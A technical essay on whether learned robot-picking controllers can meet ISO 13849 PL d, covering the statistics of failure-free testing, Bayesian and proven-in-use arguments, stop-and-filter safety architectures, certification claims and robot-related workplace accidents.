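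That is one injury every 6,000 hours, or every 18 months on the cell's schedule. Half the hazardous movements come from successful picks, so a controller that never failed a pick would still injure somebody about every three years.

The calculation also assumes that the operator reaches in at times unrelated to what the arm is doing. But failed picks cause jams, which bring the operator to the bin. If somebody were there during one in five of the hazardous failed picks, the injury rate would be 3.5 times as high.

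Comparing this injury rate with the PL d range would be wrong, because PFH measures failures of a safety function, whether or not they injure anyone. The required level of PL d, taken from the risk graph, already reflects exposure and the chance of avoiding the arm, so including them again would count them twice. With the light curtain in place, the controller performs no safety function and so has no PFH.

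The comparison makes sense only if the integrator relies on the controller for protection. If the controller had to keep the gripper out of the operator's space at all times, every hazardous movement would be a dangerous failure. In this example, a hazardous movement occurs every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the limit for PL d.

### Three million hours

By the rule of three, showing a dangerous failure rate below one per million hours at 95% confidence takes about three million hours without such a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence. Three million hours is 342 years of continuous running. The illustrative cell, which runs 4,000 hours a year, would take 750 years and make 1.5 billion picks in that time.

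A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Even a controller whose true rate of dangerous failure was a tenth of the limit would have a 26% chance of at least one such failure in three million hours.

A fleet shortens the wait, since a thousand cells on the same schedule would reach three million hours in nine months. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system, but a large robot supplier might well have a thousand arms at work. But adding up the hours from many cells requires several assumptions that testing one cell doesn't.

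All the cells have to run the same version of the controller. If the developer retrains it every month, each version runs for about 333 hours in each cell, so the supplier would need 9,000 cells to collect three million hours before the next update. With 1,000 cells, a month without a dangerous failure supports only a claim of fewer than nine dangerous failures per million hours, for a version that is no longer in use.

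The cells also have to be alike. Suppose one cell in the thousand has a dangerous failure rate of one per 10,000 hours, perhaps because its lamp is badly placed, and the others never fail. The fleet's average is one per ten million hours, well within the limit, but the operator of that one cell faces 100 times the permitted rate. The bad cell has a 74% chance of showing no failure during the nine months.

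The hours also have to be independent. A thousand cells that run from March to November all miss the low sun of midwinter, and another thousand running over the same months would miss it too. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results showing that even small departures from independence can significantly affect what an assessor may claim.

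Finally, Ladkin and Littlewood make perfect detection of failures a condition for using this mathematics. But if the arm swings through the opening while nobody is there, production continues and the log may contain nothing unusual, so a dangerous failure may go unnoticed.

Logs that record failures without their type cause a related problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine software that either allows a vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. Four errors logged in 50,000 decisions might be four needless interventions or four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such records cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

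### The case against testing alone

The classic arguments that testing cannot show very low failure rates come from two papers published in 1993. One is by Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, and the other is *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini. Neither pair denies that software can be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but they argue that nobody could have known this before the switches had been in use for a long time.

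Both papers were mainly about stricter requirements than PL d. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted their work. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for rates below one in ten million hours, which is where PL e begins, and call the PL d range moderate. But the arguments depend on the gap between the hours required and the hours available, and for a single cell that gap is already too large to close at PL d.

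Littlewood and Strigini first ask what an observer who starts with no opinion can learn from a perfect record. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of 1,000 more is therefore 50%, and the chance of a million more is about one in 1,000. For the observer to expect a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, they must have believed the chance was close to 50% before the test. In one of their examples, the prior chance has to be 46%, so the test adds almost nothing.

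Developers can correct faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement, but the improvement slows because frequent faults show up first and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a command and control system in which the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total test time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six corrections. Reaching their aviation-style target would have required removing 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

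A correction can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only apparent way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure. This is a serious difficulty for a learned controller because retraining can change every parameter, while a programmer's correction may change only a few lines of code.

Using several programs that check each other doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that if the programs actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely reveal no joint failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and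 Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Controllers trained on the same demonstrations would presumably share weaknesses too.

A developer might instead point to the training method's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n products of a method have all met a requirement, an observer with no earlier opinion should expect the next one to meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twelve monthly versions that all met the requirement, that is 13/14, or 93%. This estimate favors the developer because it assumes that all twelve versions are known to have met the requirement, and at PL d, establishing that would have taken a separate three million hours for each version.

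Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. He worries that standards will therefore leave it out, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The controller in a picking cell could be one of the practical cases, depending on what evidence the integrator can add to the test hours.

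### Adding prior evidence

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Good prior evidence can then replace some of the testing. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution. If they choose a convenient one, such as a uniform prior, its shape adds assumptions they have no evidence for. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that this can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are absent or rare.

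Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to robots whose records contain no catastrophic failures. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues developed a version for self-driving cars that also allows for a few failures.

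Their theorem applies to the picking cell if hours replace miles. Let L be the PL d limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, and G a stricter target that the developer tried to meet. The assessor has prior confidence θ that the controller meets G. If the test produces no failures, the least favourable prior assigns probability θ to a failure rate of exactly G and probability 1 − θ to a rate just above L. These rates are as close together as the assessor's stated confidence permits, so a test without failures provides as little evidence as possible to distinguish them.

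The chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−GT) at the first rate and e^(−LT) at the second. By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's confidence that the controller is within the limit is then

θe^(−GT) / [θe^(−GT) + (1 − θ)e^(−LT)].

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for T gives

T = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (L − G).

| Prior confidence θ | Test hours if G is one in ten million hours | Test hours if G is one in two million hours |
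|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.27 million | 5.89 million |
| 80% | 1.73 million | 3.12 million |
| 90% | 0.83 million | 1.49 million |
| 94% | 0.21 million | 0.39 million |
| 95% | None | None |

Starting with 90% confidence that the stricter target is met reduces the required test from three million hours to 830,000. That would still take one cell 208 years, but a fleet of 1,000 cells would finish in two and a half months.

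The saving depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who starts out 80% confident that the controller is within the limit needs twice as many test hours as one who starts at 90%, and it is hard to imagine what evidence about a learned controller could show which of them is right. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no test, because that is already the required confidence, while one who starts at 50% needs more hours than the ordinary calculation requires. The 95% in the ordinary test limits the chance that a bad controller passes, whereas the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this controller is within the limit, given the prior.

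A dangerous failure during the test would sharply reduce the assessor's confidence. Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that the controller meets the stricter target, and assumes that no such controller can fail less often than once in 100 million hours. If one dangerous failure occurs in the 830,000 hours of testing, the guaranteed confidence drops to about 17%.

The calculation is also conservative only for the specific claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad stress that the least favourable prior changes with the claim, so a prior chosen for a limit on the failure rate may be too optimistic for a claim about a year without failures.

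Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying a prior of 90% by looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. They expect much of the confidence to come from simple safety subsystems, perhaps without any machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is sensible for a car with an independent emergency stop, but it is of little use to an integrator who wants the learned controller itself to provide the protection. None of the published success rates, simulated or real, supports 90% confidence in a rate of one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

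Retraining also weakens the prior. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained component as a change in the failure rate, so the assessor needs a belief about how the new rate compares with the old one. Suppose the old version reached 95% confidence, and the assessor is 90% sure that each retraining leaves the failure rate no higher than before. In the worst case, the two doubts add up, so confidence falls to 85% for the next version and to 45% after five updates without enough new test hours. To lose only one percentage point per update, the assessor would have to be 99% sure that retraining did no harm, which requires substantial evidence about the training method.

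### Proven in use

Some standards allow a manufacturer to argue from operating history. Under IEC 61508, a supplier can try to show that existing software is "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood have heard from assessors that many developers want to "just put in the numbers" from their logs and read off a safety integrity level. They discuss a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, far more than the SIL 3 figures require, and explain why the claim would usually still fail.

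The future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, which never occurred in its operating history. If a new customer's equipment produces that combination now and then, the software will stop doing its job each time, although the new inputs are almost identical to the old ones. They also describe software whose developer assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

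A picking cell would rarely meet this condition, since a different bin or a new work jacket changes the images. The chance of failure must also stay constant, which it won't if the developer keeps retraining the controller. According to *CUBICS* (2026), the car safety standard ISO 26262 recognises proven-in-use arguments but doesn't explain how to build them for learned components whose performance depends on context and changes over time.

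A supplier could make its strongest proven-in-use argument by freezing one version and running it in a large fleet of similar cells for a year or more, though it would have to forgo improvements in the meantime. Even then, the record may not show whether the controller can avoid people. If a light curtain stopped the arm whenever somebody reached in, the controller never had to avoid anyone, and three million hours without an injury are evidence about the curtain. Engineers who test self-driving cars face the same difficulty. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove the braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their model. Removing the curtains would give the supplier better data, but it would put operators at risk from an unproven controller.

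### Testing rare events faster

Operators reach into the example cell only twice an hour, so most of the three million hours would be spent waiting for an entry. Suppose the controller's protective task is to stop the robot whenever an arm enters the bin. To stay below one dangerous failure in a million hours, the controller may miss at most one entry in two million, and showing this takes about six million entries without a miss. A machine that pushes a dummy arm into the bin every ten seconds would complete these in 1.9 years on one cell, or in a week if 100 cells each had such a machine.

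Butler and Finelli accept this kind of acceleration in principle. In their most extreme example, a system receives one input a month but testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, which cuts testing from more than a million years to 16 days. They doubt that acceleration helps with real-time systems, because these usually can't process inputs much faster than they arrive and because checking each answer takes time. Neither objection is strong here, since the operator's visits are rare, the dummy can move quickly, and a sensor inside it can register contact.

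Making six million test entries resemble real ones is harder. Repeating 500 recorded movements with the same rubber arm produces far fewer than six million independent trials. Real operators wear different gloves, lean in at odd angles and hold tools. Engineers could fit the test between monthly updates by using 100 cells, at considerable expense, but the result would apply only to the kinds of entry they thought to include.

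Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by running more of them in the conditions where failures are most likely, then weighting each result by how often its condition occurs in normal use. Salako and Muhammad cite its use in tests of self-driving cars, where it makes rare, dangerous traffic situations appear more often.

Suppose the controller has trouble with dark sleeves against a dark bin, which occur in one of every 1,000 entries. If it misses fewer than one in 10,000 of these, they add less than one miss per ten million entries to the overall rate. Showing this would take about 30,000 trials with dark sleeves against a dark bin, whereas a random sample would need 30 million entries to include that many.

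The miss rate for the other 999 entries in every 1,000 must stay below the remaining allowance of four in ten million. Showing this takes about 7.5 million further trials, unless the engineer has another good reason to think those entries are safe. Importance sampling saves trials only to the extent that someone already knows where the failures are. It also relies on the weights. If dark jackets become ten times as common in winter, this condition alone could produce one miss per million entries, twice the permitted total.

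Simulation could supply the millions of trials cheaply, but its errors are far too large to establish a miss rate of one in two million. Retraining may also change which conditions cause misses. The new version may detect dark sleeves well but overlook yellow gloves, so engineers would have to search for dangerous conditions again before concentrating trials on them.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the system around complex software so that the software doesn't need such a low failure rate. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 demands. At that rate, an operator who reaches into the picking cell 8,000 times a year would be unprotected about four times in five years. The nuclear industry therefore added separate safety mechanisms that don't depend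 on the same software.

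## Conventional safety functions around a learned controller

Robot cells can follow the same principle, with the learned controller proposing movements and separate, conventionally built safety functions limiting the arm's speed, position and force or stopping it. Germany's accident insurers issued similar requirements in 2021. *Smart but Safe*, by Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer, reports that developers must design continuously learning systems so that they can't make safety-critical decisions, and must give safety functions priority over the program that runs the work. A controller whose parameters stay fixed between updates isn't continuously learning, but it makes sense to give safety functions priority over it too, because nobody can list in advance every movement it might command.

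### From the scanner to a stopped arm

Suppose the example cell has a floor scanner set to the two-metre separation distance calculated earlier, instead of a fence. The learned controller sends target positions to the robot's motor control. The scanner sends its signal to a safety controller, a small computer that runs a fixed program and has its own connection to the circuits that stop the drives. The learned controller has no connection to the safety controller or to those circuits.

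An operator walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second while the learned controller moves the gripper towards the operator at 1.5.

| Time | Safety functions | Learned controller | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Scanner detects a leg 1,985 mm away | Commands 1.5 m/s | Moves at full speed |
| 0.1 seconds | Safety controller orders the stop | Still commands 1.5 m/s | Has moved 150 mm and starts to brake |
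| 0.4 seconds | Safety controller checks that the arm stays still | Still commands 1.5 m/s | Has stopped after another 225 mm |

By then the operator has walked 640 millimetres. The remaining 970 millimetres allow for an outstretched hand and measurement errors. The learned controller may still send commands, but they no longer move the arm. The ordinary motor control often does the braking, because cutting the power at full speed strains the machine. In that case, the safety controller monitors the braking and cuts the power if the arm slows down too late.

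The arm has to stay still until the operator has left and somebody has reset the stop. The learned controller may still have movements queued that it computed before the interruption. The integrator should make it discard these and start from a new image, since the operator may have moved the bin.

Slowing the arm in stages can avoid many full stops. In a simulated box-picking cell from *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the arm runs at full speed while the person is more than 2.4 metres away. It slows to 75, 50 and then 25% of full speed as the person approaches, and stops at 1.2 metres. These distances won't suit every cell. With the illustrative cell's assumed values, the arm needs 1.3 metres even at 25% speed, so a stop triggered at 1.2 metres would come too late.

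### The guarantee and its conditions

If the stop function works, the arm stops before an approaching person can touch it, whatever the learned controller commands. At the rate calculated earlier for a stop chain, 210 dangerous failures per billion hours, the function would fail about once in 1,200 years on this cell's schedule. Retraining the controller doesn't affect this, because the integrator based the separation distance on the arm's top speed and longest possible stop.

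The guarantee depends on a correct set-up. The scanner has to cover every route to the arm, and the safety controller has to run with the settings the integrator tested, which the learned controller must not be able to change. Suppose the integrator lets the learned controller switch off one side of the scanner field whenever a conveyor brings a new bin. A wrong signal would then leave that side unprotected, so the learned controller would be part of a safety function without anyone having assessed its safety level.

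The integrator also has to measure the arm's longest stopping distance and repeat the measurement as the brakes wear. The calculation assumes the operator is walking. A person running at 3 metres a second would cover 1.2 metres during the stop, 560 millimetres more than the calculation allows.

Engineers can search for movements that defeat a robot's protection. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes a mobile factory robot whose ordinary controller uses ceiling cameras to help it avoid people, with laser scanner fields as a backup. In a simulator, a program controlled a walking person and learned to find routes that ended in a collision with the robot. Such a search is good at exposing weaknesses, but finding none would prove little. This test also limited the person's walking speed to 1.5 metres a second and excluded cases in which the person walked into a stationary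 robot, which a protective stop can't prevent.

Finally, a stop function protects people only if the risk assessment has identified the hazard and stopping the robot removes it. Even a perfect stop of the arm does not protect anyone from a part that is already in the air.

### Stopping, switching and filtering

Stopping the robot is the simplest way to override a learned controller, but some designs instead keep the robot working or move it out of the way.

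| Design | Response to danger | What engineers have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stop | Halts the arm | Detection comes early enough for the longest stop, and a stationary arm is harmless |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Hands the arm to a program that backs away or parks it | The simpler program is safe, and the switch always comes while that program can still prevent harm |
| Filter | Replaces an unsafe command with a nearby safe one | The models of the arm and the person are accurate enough, a safe command always exists, and the filter finds it in time |

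The proof for a plain stop is the shortest because it requires almost no information about the learned controller. The proof fails for a two-legged robot, which may fall on somebody when it loses power.

Switching between controllers suits such machines better. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a well-known version, first developed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each application.

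Timing the switch to the safe controller is the hard part. Suppose the picking cell's safe controller moves the arm back from the opening. An arm moving at 1.5 metres a second needs 225 millimetres to stop before it can reverse. If the monitor switches when the gripper is 200 millimetres from the bin wall, the gripper hits the wall however good the safe controller is. The engineer therefore has to show that the safe controller can still prevent harm from every position and speed at which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge.

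Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that tightens the limits on movement as the robot approaches a danger. For a filter that keeps the arm at least d_min away from a person at distance d, the condition could be

closing speed ≤ α × (d − d_min),

where α sets how abruptly the filter intervenes. The filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the one the learned controller proposed. With α at 2 per second, a minimum distance of 0.5 metres and a person 0.8 metres away, the permitted closing speed is 0.6 metres a second. If the person stands still, the filter cuts a command of 1.5 metres a second to 0.6. If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6, the arm has to retreat at 1 metre a second. With a wall behind the gripper, no command meets the condition, so the design still needs a stop.

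A filter also needs reliable data on where the person is and how they might move. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) cites methods that deliberately overestimate the space a human arm could occupy. A larger estimate makes safety easier to prove but leaves the robot less room to work.

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) adds a layer that restricts the actions of a general-purpose learned controller without retraining it for safety. In an air hockey test, the layer kept the robot from hitting its surroundings. This is encouraging for fixed obstacles such as a bin wall, whose position an engineer can measure in advance, but less so for people, because they move.

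Filtering can also interfere with learning, because the robot makes a different movement from the one the controller proposed. In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by training the controller with an approximate version of the filter, so that it learns to stay within limits it repeatedly reaches. The exact filter still checks every command during operation. They tested the method with two humanoid robots and a human partner, which shows that it can run on real machines but does not give a failure rate. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes path-consistent filtering, which aims to keep the robot on the path the controller planned.

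For an arm bolted to the floor, few options are better than a plain stop as the main protection. Adding a filter that slows the arm or steers it away early can reduce how often the scanner triggers a stop. If the filter makes a mistake, the stop still works, so the integrator has to prove only the stop.

### The Fraunhofer IKS case

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS tried a more elaborate arrangement for Hitachi, described in *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*. A simulated arm had to move a workpiece to a target while a worker entered its space in various ways. The arm's motion planner had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), which does not ensure that its paths are safe.

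The engineers started with a list of general risk factors for AI, worked out which ones affected this planner, and chose countermeasures that act while the robot runs. Some protect the planner, and others monitor or check it. The institute calls the full set an AI Safety Envelope. The engineers then ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and counted separately how many ended safely and how many ended with the workpiece in place.

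Each countermeasure raised the share of safe runs, and using all of them together raised it more than any one alone. The share of successful runs fell, partly because the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but gives no percentages, so a factory can't judge whether the loss would be acceptable there.

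Even a perfect result in these tests would fall well short of demonstrating PL d. At 95% confidence, 10,000 scenarios without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 3 in 10,000. The illustrative cell's operator reaches in 8,000 times a year, so that rate would mean two or three collisions annually. The institute's claim that the envelope makes an unreliable AI function into a dependable subsystem therefore goes too far. To support it, engineers would have to grade the envelope itself like any other safety function. A related paper, *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), more cautiously concludes that the measures work in simulation and prepare the way for use in safety-critical systems.

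### What the Mantis MR-1 certificate covers

A certificate for the safety functions around a robot's AI can be mistaken for a certificate of the AI itself. Mantis Robotics' press release *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) describes the MR-1 as the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm certified to those standards. The arm monitors its surroundings for moving objects and adjusts its speed. It carries 5 kilograms, reaches 900 millimetres and moves at up to 10 metres a second. At that speed, a full load has 250 joules of kinetic energy, about 44 times as much as at the picking cell's 1.5 metres a second, so safety depends heavily on the arm slowing down in time.

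According to Mantis, the testing company SGS Fimko certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, and all its safety features reach PL d. Mantis counts 47 safety functions, compared with 17 in the most widely used robots. A maker could count a speed limit on six joints as one function or as six, so a buyer needs a list of the functions and the hazard each one addresses to interpret the total.

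PL d limits how often faults disable the object detection, but the buyer also has to know how small an object the sensors detect, at what distance, and whether dark clothing makes a difference. Mantis credits "Physical AI" for the arm's ability to work near people but doesn't specify whether the certified detection contains trained components, which would be much harder to grade.

The press release doesn't mention Part 2 of ISO 10218, which covers finished cells, so a buyer who adds a gripper and a bin of metal brackets still needs a risk assessment for the combination. The "safe-out-of-the-box" claim can't cover tools the buyer attaches later, such as a blade. Mantis also doesn't list any learned task behaviour as certified. If a customer installed a learned picking controller on the MR-1, the certified functions could limit its movements as they would a scripted program's, but the certificate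 would not be evidence that the controller picks the right part, holds it firmly or chooses a sensible path.

### Hazards that remain after a stop

A thrown part can travel beyond the area the scanner monitors. If the gripper loses a bracket one metre above the floor while moving at 1.5 metres a second, the bracket lands about 70 centimetres away. At the MR-1's top speed, it would land 4.5 metres away, where it could hit someone who never triggered a sensor. Lee and colleagues attribute 12 of the 369 Korean accidents to flying objects, such as parts or tools that came off a robot. The remedy is a screen or a lower speed limit, based on the worst grip the learned controller might choose.

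A protective stop can make a robot drop its load. Braking from 1.5 metres a second in 0.3 seconds pulls a two-kilogram bracket sideways with a force of about 10 newtons. A controller that grips the bracket by a corner might hold it during normal movement but lose it in a sudden stop. A vacuum gripper can release its load if the stop also cuts the air supply. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) notes in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping an action midway can create risks, and he recommends withdrawing a robot's authorization at random moments and comparing what it does with an approved plan. In the picking cell, the integrator could trigger the stop at random points in a few hundred picks and record every part that slips.

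Stopping a robot doesn't free someone it has already trapped. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, citing the Detroit News, reported that colleagues of a mechanic who died at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan in April 2025 had to call a plant electrician to help raise the robot arm from his shoulder. The cell therefore needs a way to move the arm by hand without power, and workers need to practise using it.

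An operator can cut a hand on a sharp workpiece, or burn it on one that has just left a furnace, even when the arm is still. Sharp tools also leave little time to stop the arm once they touch someone. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments at the German Aerospace Center in which a lightweight robot moved a screwdriver, a knife and a needle against animal tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue.

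A wrong part can cause harm long after it leaves the cell. If the controller makes two million picks a year and confuses two similar brackets once in 10,000 picks, it puts 200 wrong brackets a year into the fixture, and these may end up in vehicle seats. Safety scanners don't detect this error, so the factory needs a separate check of each part, such as a gauge that accepts only the right shape.

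Frequent stops give staff a reason to bypass the safeguards. Suppose passers-by trigger the floor scanner 20 times an hour and each stop lasts 15 seconds. The cell loses five minutes an hour, or about 42 picks, and somebody under pressure to meet a target may shrink the scanner field or cover a sensor. An integrator can reduce the temptation by moving the walkway or slowing the arm in stages. In the Stellantis case, the mechanic's family claims in a lawsuit that somebody had used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism electronically. The machine's supplier replies that safe working procedures would have prevented the accident, and the court hasn't settled the dispute.

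### Injuries during set-up and maintenance

The largest gap in success trials concerns the people who install and repair the robot. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in official records. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power hit the person. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The records describe the task in 17 of these, and in 12 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. Some of this rise may come from the records becoming more detailed.

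Less severe injuries have more varied causes. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved no more than seven days off work. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 58% of the claims, overexertion for 21%, and falls, slips and trips for 11%. The robot was unpowered in at least 19% of cases, so a better controller or stop function would not have prevented those injuries. Claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues think safety standards may have contributed, but they did not adjust for the number of robots or hours of exposure.

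*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 severe accidents in US reports from 2015 to 2022. The 54 that involved stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The study recommends safeguards that can detect individual hands and limbs, which a floor scanner that detects legs can't do.

The best-known accident during set-up happened at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, on 29 June 2015. DW's *Volkswagen* (2015) reported that a 22-year-old contractor was helping to install a stationary robot when it grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate. He died in hospital. According to Controls Drives Automation's *Robot kills worker at VW plant* (2015), he was reportedly inside the safety cage, where it could not protect him, while a colleague outside was unhurt.

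Fox Business' *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany* reported that, within days of the accident, Volkswagen had initially concluded that the cause was human error rather than a fault in the robot. Prosecutors were still considering charges, and the trade magazine Automobilwoche quoted the company as supporting the official investigation, which was still open. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer later attributed the accident to a configuration error. Both explanations could be true, since a person may have entered the wrong configuration, but neither establishes why the robot could move with somebody inside. The AI Incident Database lists the case but notes that no AI was linked to the robot, so it is evidence about set-up work rather than learned controllers.

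Restarting a robot is dangerous for the same reason. In September 2026, a worker in his forties died after a robot crushed him at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea. Police believe that he and a colleague had gone under the stopped robot to inspect it, and that the colleague came out first and restarted it, thinking the worker had left too (서울신문, *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져*, 2026). The company says that workers had been told to leave after a fault during a pallet-loading test, but nobody noticed that he was still inside, tidying products (설, *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, 2026). Both accounts describe a restart without a reliable check that the cell was empty.

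A light curtain or a door switch can't provide that check alone, because both return to normal once a person is completely inside. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarises a 2019 US case in which a worker entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser, closed the interlocked door and was struck by the arm. Sensors that cover the interior can help, as can a reset button placed where whoever presses it can see anyone inside. For jobs outside normal production, Layne recommends shutting off the power completely and locking it out. If each worker fits a personal padlock, nobody can restore the power until the last one has come out.

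A test of 1,000 picks doesn't cover this work, because the arm is already installed, everyone stands outside, and the trial often ends when something jams. But a technician investigating a failed pick may want to stand close to the moving arm to see the cause. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 US case in which a worker adjusted a sensor, had the robots restarted and watched two complete cycles without incident. During the third, he stepped into one robot's area, and the arm killed him.

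Watching earlier cycles is even less help in predicting the next movement of a robot with a learned controller, because the technician's own arm in the camera image may change that movement. A technician who has to be inside the cell while the robot has power needs the reduced speed limit and an enabling switch. For most faults, replaying the recorded camera images outside the cell would be safer.

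## Learned components that perform a safety function

A floor scanner stops the arm for a passing trolley as well as for a person, and it can't tell whether a hand is close to the gripper. A neural network that reads camera images could ignore the trolley and detect a hand near the gripper, so robot makers have good reason to want one in the stop function. Suppose the integrator of the illustrative cell replaces the light curtain with such a network. A camera above the bin takes 30 images a second, and the arm has to stop when the network detects a person. The network performs a safety function, so the integrator has to show that the function reaches PL d.

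### From missed images to missed people

Suppose the network detects a person in 99.9% of the test images that contain one. The operator reaches into the bin twice an hour, and the arm stops in time if the network detects the hand in at least one of the first few images. The rate of dangerous failure depends on how the missed images are distributed across these reaches.

| How the misses occur | Chance of missing an entry | Dangerous failures per hour | On the cell's schedule |
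|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image, with five images to react | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Once in 125 billion years |
| Independently in each image, with two images to react | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Once in 125 years |
| In every image of one entry in 1,000, and never otherwise | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | Eight times a year |

All three rows have the same detection rate, but the dangerous failure rate in the bottom row is a trillion times that in the top row. The top row is far better than PL e requires, the middle row is in the PL c range, and the bottom row is 20 times the highest rate allowed for PL a.

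The bottom row is the most concerning. A dark sleeve in front of a dark bin looks almost the same 33 milliseconds later, so if the network misses the arm in one image, it will probably miss it in the next. Such misses are systematic failures, so every copy of the network has the same weakness, and a new camera of the same type won't help.

A real detector will have some misses that last one image and others that persist. The PL d limit calculated earlier allows at most one missed entry in two million. If the detector misses one image in 1,000 overall, persistent misses can therefore make up no more than one in 2,000 of the missed images. The detection rate doesn't measure that share. A developer could raise the rate from 99.9% to 99.95% by removing only single-image misses, without making the operator any safer.

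The number of test images can overstate the evidence in the same way. Suppose a developer tests the network on 100,000 images from 500 recorded entries, 200 from each. If results within an entry have a correlation of 0.9, the images are equivalent to about 555 independent ones, according to the formula used earlier for picks from the same bin.

False alarms limit how sensitive the developer can make the network. It processes 108,000 images an hour, so a false alarm in 0.1% of them would stop the arm up to 108 times an hour. Requiring three detections in a row would nearly eliminate random false alarms, but would delay every stop by at least two images. At the walking and arm speeds assumed for the floor scanner, that delay adds about 200 millimetres to the separation distance. Requiring three detections also wouldn't help if the network mistakes an object, such as a coat on a hook, for a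 person in every image.

### Omron's argument from changing error rates

Omron, which makes robots and safety sensors, concludes in *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?* that AI belongs only in the parts of a robot that don't protect people. It argues mainly that functional safety calculations assume a constant probability of failure, while an AI system's error probability changes with its inputs. A good test result is therefore "only a single sample at one point in time".

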